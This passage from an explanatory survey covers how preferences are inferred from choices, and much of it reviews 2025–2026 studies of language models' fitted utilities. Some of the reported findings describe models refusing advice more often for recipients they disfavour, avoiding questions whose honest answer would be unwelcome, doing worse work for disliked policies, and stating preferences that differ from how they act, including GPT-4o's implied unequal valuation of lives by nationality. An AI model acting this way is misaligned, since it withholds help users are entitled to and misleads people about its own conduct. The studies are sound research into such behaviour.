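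In the paper's main example, an agent called Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. An identical doughnut shop is closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense if she wanted doughnuts all along.

Invented numbers show how discounting explains it. Suppose doughnuts are worth 5 to Alice and the café is worth 10. The nearer doughnut shop is 4 minutes away in another direction, the second shop is 5 minutes away, and the café is 2 minutes beyond the second shop. With *k* equal to 1 per minute, the café is worth 10/8 = 1.25 at the start and the nearer doughnuts are worth 5/5 = 1, so Alice heads for the café. At the door of the second shop, the doughnuts are worth 5 and the café is worth 10/3 = 3.33, so Alice goes in. This happens only if the café is worth between 8 and 15. Alice would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop if the café were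 worth less than 8, and would have walked on to the café if it were worth more than 15. A single walk that ends in a doughnut shop is thus evidence that Alice prefers the café, and of roughly how strong that preference is.

Alice is a Naive agent, Evans and colleagues' term for one that doesn't foresee its own change of mind. Beth, a Sophisticated agent with similar preferences, foresees hers and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If the detour adds a minute, the café is worth 10/9 = 1.11 at the start, still more than the nearer doughnuts.

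Their program considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of agent, and weighs each by how probable it makes the observed walks. Several explanations often remain plausible. If Beth's route passes a closed noodle shop, she may have been avoiding temptation or may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with people's in three experiments. In the first, 120 people knew that the agent had accurate information and had previously gone to the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation of walks like Alice's and Beth's. In the second, people wrote their own explanations without this background. They more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple liking for one shop, and their top three explanations were also the program's. In the third, an agent ate doughnuts on two occasions and took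 Beth's detour to the café on another. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 people agreed. A version of the program without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise, which made its predictions of later choices vague.

The 54 per cent in the third result had a margin of error of 7 points either way, so people may have been evenly split. Even so, it suggests that they weren't simply counting visits. The experiments also compare the program with human judgement rather than with the truth, since nobody knows what an imaginary diner really wants. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard as a priority for further work.

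### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) showed that uncertainty can help an observer learn preferences, although it looks like an obstacle in the umbrella case. The paper studies inverse decision theory, in which an observer infers from a person's series of yes-or-no decisions how that person weighs the two possible mistakes. Suppose an official must decide whether to quarantine a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. The decision shows how the official balances public health against individual freedom if the traveller has symptoms and no test result. It reveals nothing about the official if a perfectly accurate test has come back negative, because nobody would order a quarantine then.

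The best rule for such decisions is a threshold on the chance of rain. If carrying an umbrella has a disutility of 2 and keeps the agent completely dry, the agent should take it when the chance of rain times the disutility of getting wet exceeds 2. The threshold is 2/10, or 20 per cent, for the first agent in the table and 2/3, or 67 per cent, for the second. Both agents leave the umbrella when the forecast is 0 per cent and take it when the forecast is 100 per cent, so those choices can't be used to distinguish them. At 50 per cent, only the first agent takes it.

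Laidlaw and Russell also showed that ln(2/δ)/(*p*ε) decisions are enough for an observer to find the threshold to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where *p* measures how often forecasts fall close to the threshold. If forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, *p* is 1, and 74 mornings are enough to find the threshold to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. For the first agent, that would put the cost of getting wet between 8 and 13.3. If forecasts near the threshold are a tenth as common, the observer needs about 740 mornings. If every forecast is 0 or 100 per cent, no number of mornings is enough.

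The method also works for some agents who decide badly. An emergency doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate when deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the doctor makes the best possible use of those two measurements, an observer who knows which measurements the doctor uses can find the doctor's threshold about as easily as before. An observer who doesn't know can still find it if further conditions hold, but needs to see many more decisions.

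The method handles false beliefs less well. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the agent uses its information correctly to minimize expected cost. The second umbrella agent, who believes the chance of rain is 50 per cent whatever the forecast, would leave the umbrella at home every day and would appear not to mind getting wet. Like robust ordinal regression, the threshold rule also can't account for choice noise. If an agent once takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is 15 per cent and once leaves it when the chance is 25 per cent, no threshold fits both choices.

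Some mistakes also help an observer infer an agent's preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes two rewards that an agent can reach only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational agent avoids both rewards regardless of which it prefers, so the observer can't infer its preference from its choice. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the reward it prefers, but the observer has to know that the agent is over-optimistic to benefit from this.

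### Agents that are still learning

So far each agent has had settled habits. But someone new to a canteen has to try the lunches to find out which are good, so their early choices partly reflect ignorance. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) worked out what an observer can infer in such cases from seeing only the agent's choices, not how much the agent enjoyed them.

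What an observer can learn about an agent's preferences depends on how the agent itself learns. Suppose we know only that the agent has "no regret", which means that its average shortfall, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which option is best by assuming that it is whatever the agent took last, but can't be certain of anything more. A newcomer who takes lunch A every day might love A and hate the others, or might like all three equally, and would have no regret in either case. The observer therefore can't predict what the newcomer will choose when A sells out.

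The observer can learn much more if the agent's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern, in which the agent takes better options more often but never stops taking the others. The observer records how often the agent has taken each option and uses logarithms to convert the shares into utilities. If the shares for A, B and C approach 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the differences in utility approach those of the Bradley–Terry fit. The observer has to know the amount of noise in advance and wait until the agent has tried every option once.

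The early choices distort the estimate for a while. Suppose the newcomer picks at random for 30 days, taking each lunch ten times, and then chooses A, B and C in the ratio 4:2:1. After 70 more days the totals are 50, 30 and 20, so A looks only 2.5 times as popular as C, rather than 4 times. If the newcomer continues for 700 days instead of 70, the ratio rises to 3.7. Leaving out the first month would correct the estimate sooner, if the forecaster could tell when the learning stopped.

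An agent that always takes the best option is easy to predict on a familiar set of options and hard to predict on a new one. Boltzmann agents are more informative, but real learners may not be like them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect Boltzmann agent would need to know the exact value of every option, which people don't.

### When the outcome depends on others

In games, what an agent gets depends on others' choices as well as its own. An agent who prefers lunch A may take B because it expects a long queue for A. Predicting that choice requires knowing what the agent thinks others will choose.

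Generosity is especially easy to misread. Suppose two players each receive ten tokens and can put any number into a common fund. Each token in the fund returns 0.4 to the player who gave it and 0.8 to the other player, so the giver loses 0.6. In a single round, a selfish player gives nothing. If there is a second round in which the partner copies whatever the player gave in the first, each token given in the first round brings back another 0.8 in the second, for a net gain of 0.2. A selfish player who plans ahead will then give everything in the first round, while a selfish player who thinks only about the current round will still give nothing. A forecaster who ignores planning would call the player who plans ahead generous and the other selfish, even though both have the same preferences.

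### The Preference-Behavior Model

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to separate the two parts by estimating them together. Their Preference-Behavior Model, which they published in October 2026, gives an outcome the utility

[*m*((1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*) − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *vE*] / 10

where *X* is the agent's own payoff, *Y* is its partner's and *E* is an environmental outcome that pays neither of them anything. The weight *m* is for money, and *a* is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's payoff. The weight *q* is for equality, and is negative for an agent that likes a gap between the payoffs. The weight *v* is for the environment. Ignoring the sign of *q*, the three weights *m*, *q* and *v* add up to 1. In the single-round game above, an agent who cares only about money gives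 tokens if *a* is above 3/7, because at that point 0.8 to the partner is worth as much as 0.6 to itself.

Five more numbers describe how the agent gets from utility to action:

- a discount on later rounds;
- the probability of considering only the current round;
- precision, which is how reliably the agent takes actions with higher values;
- a tendency to repeat or avoid its previous action;
- the probability of a lapse, in which it picks an action at random.

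The selfish player in the two-round game gives tokens only if it values the second round at more than three quarters of the first, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The model then weights each way of deciding by its probability. In a simplified case with only two actions, an agent might give with probability 0.9 when it plans ahead and 0.1 when it doesn't, plan ahead three times in four, and lapse into a random choice 4 per cent of the time. The chance that it gives is 0.96 × (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) + 0.04 × 0.5, or 69 per cent. Fitting the model means finding which combinations of preferences and decision habits make the recorded actions probable. The starting assumptions favour a far-sighted and consistent agent, so the fitted model includes other habits only when the recorded actions are evidence for them.

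The agents were three language models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played three types of game, lasting one to five rounds, against a scripted partner. The prompt disclosed the partner's rule. One was a public goods game like the example above. In the collective-risk dilemma, players might lose some of the tokens they had kept if together they contributed too little. In the common-pool resource dilemma, players drew on a shared stock that could collapse, and each player's effort reduced the other's returns. Abels and colleagues created 500 versions of each game, with different stakes, partners and starting payoffs. Separately from the games, they gave the models 15 sets of choices of the kind economists use to measure preferences, such as how to divide money between oneself and someone else.

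When the language models had no instructions about what to value, their separate choices implied that all three gave their partner's payoff as much weight as their own, and gave the environment considerable weight. In the games, the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero and the weight on the environment was much lower. To check whether planning explained the difference, Abels and colleagues looked at final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan for. All three models still earned more for themselves, in all three games, than the separate choices predicted.

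In other runs, the prompt described one of 23 sets of priorities. The fitted weights broadly followed the instructions, but more closely in some games than in others. Agents told to care only about the environment, for example, had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. A model that fitted both preferences and decision habits to the data predicted decisions in new versions of the same game better than one that took the instructed preferences as given. It also did better than one that fitted the preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning.

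Abels and colleagues then used the model fitted to one game, unchanged, to predict agents' actions in another, and compared it with a perfect planner given the instructed preferences. The transferred model predicted the agents' actions correctly more often than the planner in most of the 18 combinations of language model and pair of games, and slightly less often in the rest. It always gave more probability to the actions the agents took, but the planner is easy to beat on this measure because it treats almost every action other than its own choice as impossible. Models fitted to the collective-risk game transferred best, possibly because that game shares features with both of the others.

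The evidence doesn't clearly show that games reveal preferences and separate questions don't, because the failure in the final rounds concerns agents without instructions, while the successful transfers concern agents with explicit and often extreme ones. An agent told to care only about equality is likely to behave recognisably in any game. For the agents with instructions, the separate choices also tracked the games fairly well on equality and, for two of the three language models, on concern for the partner, but less well on money and the environment. The transfer test moved decision habits along with preferences, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from the preferences.

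Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and decision habits together doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate them, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. The experiment was also easier than most real games in that each agent knew its partner's rule. An agent facing an unknown partner may doubt that the partner will copy it. A selfish agent with that doubt gives nothing in the first round even if it plans ahead, just like a selfish agent that doesn't plan. As with the umbrella, the forecaster could ask the agent what it expects.

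## Testing whether learned preferences predict new decisions

If a model fitted to 60 of the lunch choices predicts the other 30 well, that is only weak evidence for the model, because a table of the recorded shares would do about as well. A stronger test is to hold out choices that such a table doesn't cover.

### What to hold out

The possible tests run roughly from weak to strong:

| Held out | In the lunch example | What the model needs to pass |
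|---|---|---|
| Repeats of a pair | Ten of the 30 choices between A and B | A stable agent and a good estimate of the noise |
| New pairs | All 30 choices between A and C | Utilities that fit on one scale |
| New options | Every choice that involves C | Features that explain the preferences |
| New menus | Choices from A, B and C together | The right assumption about how menus affect choices |
| A different kind of decision | How hard the agent works when lunch A is the prize | A preference that also affects this kind of action |

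The Bradley–Terry model passes the test with new pairs, since it predicts the choices between A and C from the other 60 choices. It can't be tested on new options if its only information about each lunch is the name. The right test depends on what the forecaster will use the model for. Testing on repeated choices is enough for a canteen that wants to predict next week's sales of A and B, but a canteen that plans to add lunch D needs the test with new options.

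Splitting the recorded choices at random usually tests the model only on pairs it has already seen, because most pairs end up on both sides of the split. To test new pairs, the forecaster has to remove every comparison of those pairs from the training data. Even then, if the forecaster breaks the ranking A, B, C into pairs and holds out only A over C, the other two pairs imply the answer. When a model will have to predict choices by new people or on new problems, the forecaster should hold out all the choices of some people, as the Centaur team did, or all the choices on some problems, as the CPC18 organisers did.

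The forecaster should also avoid using the test choices to pick a model. If 20 models each guess at random on 30 choices, the best will typically get about 20 right, or 67 per cent, which would look impressive for the lunch agent. The forecaster can avoid this problem by picking the model with one set of held-out choices and reporting its score on another.

### Measures of success

Accuracy is the share of choices for which the model gave the highest probability to the option the agent took. It is easy to understand, but it ignores how confident the model was. If the agent chose A over B in seven of ten held-out lunch choices, B over C in six of ten, and A over C in eight of ten, any model that ranks A over B over C gets 21 of the 30 right, or 70 per cent, however confident it is.

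Log loss, or the average negative log-likelihood, takes confidence into account. On these 30 choices, a Bradley–Terry model with scores of 4, 2 and 1 has a log loss of 0.60. A model that gives the option it ranks higher a 95 per cent chance in every pair has a log loss of 0.93, worse than the 0.69 of a coin toss, because log loss heavily penalises each of the nine choices it got wrong.

A model is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts, so that those it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. The overconfident model is badly calibrated because its 95 per cent predictions come true only 70 per cent of the time. A model can also be calibrated overall and still give the wrong chances for particular pairs. In the original 90 choices, a model that always gives the favourite a 71 per cent chance is right 71 per cent of the time, but it is too confident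 about neighbouring lunches and not confident enough about A over C. Checking each pair separately reveals both errors.

A common measure for rankings is the Kendall distance, the number of pairs of options that the predicted and actual rankings put in opposite orders. If the model predicts A, B, C and the agent's ranking is B, A, C, the distance is 1. If the agent's ranking is C, B, A, the distance is 3, the maximum for three options. Hüllermeier and Słowiński point out that this measure treats mistakes at the top and bottom of a ranking equally. The rankings B, A, C and A, C, B are both at a distance of 1 from the prediction, but the model got the agent's favourite wrong only if the agent's ranking is B, A, C. Search engine researchers therefore often use discounted cumulative gain, which gives more weight to the top positions.

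### The ceiling set by choice noise

Even a model with the lunch agent's exact probabilities can't predict every choice. It does best by predicting the more likely lunch each time, which gives the same 64 correct predictions out of 90, or 71 per cent, as the simple ranking. No model given only the lunches on offer can do better on average on new choices by this agent. Information about the day or the agent's mood might raise this limit if it explains some of what now looks like noise.

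The other measures have limits too. The lowest expected log loss a model can achieve is 0.59. If the agent ranks all three lunches according to the Plackett–Luce model, the best predicted ranking, A, B, C, will misorder an average of 0.87 of the three pairs.

An accuracy of 68 per cent may therefore be excellent. Guessing gets 50 per cent and a perfect model gets 71, so a model with 68 per cent achieves about 85 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing. But 30 test choices are too few to measure this well. A perfect model's score on them has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so it could easily score 63 or 79 per cent.

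To estimate the ceiling on prediction accuracy for a new agent, the forecaster can ask each question twice. The share of matching answers is usually lower than the ceiling, because both answers are noisy and a prediction is checked against only one. For example, an agent who chooses A over B two times in three gives the same answer twice with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, or 56 per cent, but a model that always predicts A is right 67 per cent of the time.

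The ceiling on accuracy also depends on the questions. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, people gave their usual answer almost every time on easy pairs, but less than 90 per cent of the time on controversial ones. No model could therefore sustain 90 per cent accuracy on the controversial pairs, although the same accuracy would be poor on the easy ones.

### Language models as test subjects

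Language models are easier to test than most agents. A researcher can ask a model thousands of questions, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers don't affect later ones, then give it tasks and observe the results.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this approach to test whether language models have consistent preferences about the world. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used active learning to choose which pairs to ask about.

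They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome has its own average utility and its own amount of noise. If outcomes *x* and *y* have average utilities μₓ and μᵧ and noise with standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ, the probability that a model chooses *x* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability using the normal curve. This model needs about 1,000 numbers to describe all 124,750 pairs.

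The fitted utilities predicted test choices more accurately for larger and more capable language models, which also had fewer preference cycles. Among three outcomes chosen at random, the largest models had a cycle less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a model that answers randomly. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

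Part of this trend may come from lower noise instead of better-organised preferences. The larger models were also more decisive, which leaves fewer near-ties for a fitted utility to get wrong. Random answers also create cycles, so a more decisive model will have fewer cycles even if its preferences are no more orderly. But the results show that one scale describes the largest models' answers well.

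Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about saving different numbers of lives in different countries. For each country, they fitted a curve in which utility rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of lives saved. They calculated from these curves that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though its answer might be no if someone asked directly whether it had such a preference.

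Most of these tests used new pairs of familiar outcomes in the same format. One test asked questions that required a written answer, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Because the questions had more options and a new format, this is some evidence that the utilities describe more than a habit of answering "A" or "B". But the questions were hypothetical, so the answers were still stated preferences.

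### Do preferred rewards improve a model's work?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested a different kind of decision. People often work harder for something they want. If a language model's fitted utilities affect its effort in the same way, the model should write a better essay when a good essay will bring about an outcome it prefers.

Zhou and Ackerman began by repeating the standard procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes came from four domains, of which three involved saving the lives of different numbers of people or animals, grouped by religion, nationality or species, and the fourth consisted of political policies. In each domain, they held out 5 per cent of the pairs and fitted utilities to comparisons from the rest. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out pairs on average,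 and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and domain.

The lunch agent's ceiling of 71 per cent doesn't apply here, because Zhou and Ackerman used a setting that removes nearly all random variation from a model's answers. Many of the pairs were also probably easy. For example, the models almost always preferred saving more members of a group to saving fewer. But accuracy was still 92.1 per cent on the policies, which had no such numbers.

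In the main experiment, each model was told that it was in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model wrote two entries for the same task, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. The four tasks were an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on the causes of a technical failure, and a translation from Chinese. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

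The experiment produced 8,400 pairs of entries. Zhou and Ackerman also ran comparisons that changed something else in the prompt, to check that the models could improve their work and that the judges would notice the improvement.

| Prompt for one entry | Prompt for the other entry | Wins for the first, excluding ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reward | Less preferred reward | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
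| Preferred reward | Care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Care at a children's hospital, plus urging to do its best | Care at a children's hospital | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred rewards made no detectable difference. They didn't reliably improve the entries in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas urging did so in 25. Urging also made the entries longer and richer in vocabulary, while rewards had almost no effect on such features. The researchers also tried letting the models reason before writing, but only for essays, and the result was the same.

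There was room for improvement on the hospital prompt, since urging did better than it even though the preferred rewards did not. The result also doesn't seem to be due to the rewards being too similar. When Zhou and Ackerman divided the pairs into ten groups by the gap in utility, the preferred reward's share of wins varied between 47 and 57 per cent without a clear trend.

### What the null result means

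The interval is consistent with a small effect, with preferred rewards winning up to about 54 per cent of the time. Even that figure would overstate the practical difference, because the judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 pairs.

The models may not have believed the promise. A model that thinks the sponsor is fictional has no reason to work harder, however much it likes the reward, because it doesn't expect better work to make the reward more likely. A reader raised this objection to *do llms have desires*, Ackerman's LessWrong post about the work. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the models' work. When the models reasoned in writing, they also seemed to accept the scenario much more often than they doubted it.

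The reply is only partly convincing. The harmful outcomes included research into biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Developers train models to avoid helping with such research, so mentioning it might disrupt a model's writing whether or not the model believes the sponsor exists. Urging is also inconclusive, because it is a direct instruction and developers train models to follow instructions. It shows that the models could do better and that the judges could tell, but not that any promised benefit would motivate the models.

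Ackerman explains that urging made no difference on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, so the researchers looked for writing tasks where it did. That was sensible, because a test of motivation needs a task on which extra effort helps. But it means that the benefit of urging doesn't extend to language models' work in general.

Dislike may matter more than liking. The ten groups included one clearly positive result, among the pairs with the largest gap in utility. According to Ackerman, this result came entirely from the political policies, and the models seemed to do worse work for policies they disliked rather than better work for those they liked. The researchers noticed this single pattern afterwards, so it needs a separate test.

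Zhou and Ackerman are right that consistent answers to questions about preferences are not evidence that a model will work harder for what it prefers. Ackerman also says in a post that seemingly misaligned preferences are "likely not a safety concern". The experiment can't support that claim, because effort is only one way a preference can affect behaviour. A model that advises people where to send money could act on its preferences without trying any harder.

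### Donation advice and refusals

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of advice. They asked five leading language models, which they don't name, to choose between possible donation recipients in all 2,556 pairs from a set of 72. From the choices they calculated Elo ratings, the version of Bradley–Terry scores used in chess. They then measured the rank correlation between each model's ratings and its behaviour in separate conversations. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

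| Behaviour | Rank correlation with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two recipients a user should choose | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advice on how to divide $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Willingness to give advice about a recipient | 0.57 to 0.83 |

The advice on pairs is a fairly weak test of transfer. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, and the prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. Willingness to advise is a better test because it isn't an answer to a question about preferences. Slama and colleagues measured it by how many attempts it took to get a usable answer, and all five models refused more often for recipients they preferred less. The correlations don't show that preferences caused the refusals, since a controversial recipient might both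 rank low and make a model cautious.

The links were much weaker when the models did a task instead of giving advice. Slama and colleagues asked them yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear link. Even for the model with the strongest link, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between its most and least preferred recipients.

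They found no effect on longer tasks that required web searches or computer security skills. That is weak evidence, because these tests covered only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect. Still, as in Zhou and Ackerman's study, fitted preferences predicted further choices much better than they predicted the quality of a model's work.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

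Whether a language model can have a revealed preference depends on what counts as a consequence for it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, treat the work itself as the consequence. They gave 20 models a choice between two tasks and required them to start on the one they chose. One experiment offered a short or a long version of the same task. Another offered two questions to answer, mostly from Quora, and a third offered two pieces of professional work from the GDPval collection.

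The order of the options strongly affected some models' choices. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and added a constant to the Bradley–Terry model to represent the advantage of coming first. For Llama 3.3 70B on the professional tasks, coming first multiplied the odds of a task being chosen by 257, so the model would almost always choose the first of two equally attractive tasks. Models that reasoned before answering generally had smaller order effects, perhaps because they considered both options more fully.

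After this correction, the models still had clear preferences. They picked the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions with a high risk that an honest answer would be unwelcome. The odds that a model would choose such a question were about a sixth of the odds for an otherwise similar one.

Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that cycles were rarer among more capable models. Order effects complicate the comparison, because an agent that often picks the first option will produce cycles when the order varies. Leaving out the models with the strongest order effects weakened the trend only moderately for the Quora questions. For the professional tasks, the remaining trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

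The design also limits what the scores can predict. The 200 main questions formed 20 groups of ten, each with one question from every category, so the scores can show which categories a model prefers. But the models never compared questions from different groups, so a prediction for two such questions depends heavily on the prior, as it would for lunches that no comparison connects.

The study's main results describe the models' choices but don't test predictions of held-out choices. They do show that a language model's preferences can affect which tasks it does. This is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's result, because an agent may choose the task it prefers and still do every task equally well.

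### Stated and inferred preferences

People's stated preferences often differ from what they do, and the same seems to be true of language models. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, a study of medical decisions, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models descriptions of patients. They asked for the probability that the patient had a particular condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. From the answers, they inferred how much each model penalized a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral. They also asked each model to state these penalties itself.

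Predictions based on a model's stated weighting of errors can be wrong. If the model cannot defer and missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to diagnose the condition whenever its probability is above 1/5. If missing a case is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/10. When a model reports a ratio of nine but acts on a ratio of four, its stated ratio predicts that it will diagnose a patient whose probability is 15 per cent, but it won't. Yamin and colleagues found that models often erred in this direction, exaggerating how much worse they treated a missed case than a false alarm.

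The costs that the models stated for each condition matched between 24 and 58 per cent of their decisions, depending on the model, while the inferred costs matched between 61 and 82 per cent. This comparison favours the inferred costs, because Yamin and colleagues estimated them from the same decisions used to test them and don't mention holding any out. A high match rate can also explain little, because in some settings the models deferred almost every time, and a very low cost for deferral would match most of those decisions.

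A better test is whether the inferred costs predict what happens when the prompt changes. Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use and predicted how much their decisions would improve, assuming their beliefs stayed the same. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. The researchers then gave the models the correct probabilities and predicted the improvement again, this time assuming the costs stayed the same. The correlation was −0.26, so the method had no useful predictive power. Seeing a probability changed how the models decided as well as what they believed, and in particular made them less willing to defer.

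When the researchers re-estimated the costs after each change, the correlations rose to 0.91 and 0.75. These figures show that the decision model can describe the new behaviour, but they don't measure how well it forecasts, because the new estimates used decisions made after the change.

Stated and inferred preferences can also differ because the questions differ. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models from 2024 to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they trusted human experts and algorithms with various tasks. Every model rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The researchers then showed the models ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and told them to bet $100 on one of the two. The expert was more accurate in half of the trials and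 the algorithm in the other half, so a model that always bet on the more accurate one would have chosen each half the time. On predictions of students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 70 per cent of the time.

The models' ratings would therefore have predicted their bets poorly. But the bets came with a record of past predictions, while the rating questions gave no information about accuracy. The models might have answered differently because of this, not because they misreported their preferences. The bets were also imaginary, so in the terms used for the lunch agent, both the ratings and the bets were stated preferences. Abels and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing preferences fitted to separate questions with actual play in the final rounds of games, and they still found a gap.

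### Finding the cause of a failed prediction

The pattern of a model's errors often suggests what went wrong.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is low but close to the agent's ceiling | Choice noise | Compare models by log loss, or look for circumstances that explain the noise |
| Accuracy is good but log loss is worse than a coin toss | Overconfidence | Add a prior or allow for more noise |
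| Repeats go well but new pairs go badly | Cycles, or a circumstance missing from the record | Multiply the odds around each loop, and record the circumstances |
| Familiar options go well but new ones go badly | Missing features, or features that always varied together | Collect examples in which the features vary separately |
| Pairs go well but larger menus go badly | Similar options or menu effects | Collect choices from larger menus |
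| The agent favours whichever option comes first | Order effects | Vary the order and include it in the model |
| Answers go well but actions go badly | Different beliefs or planning, or a preference that doesn't affect the action | Ask what the agent expects, and collect examples of the action itself |
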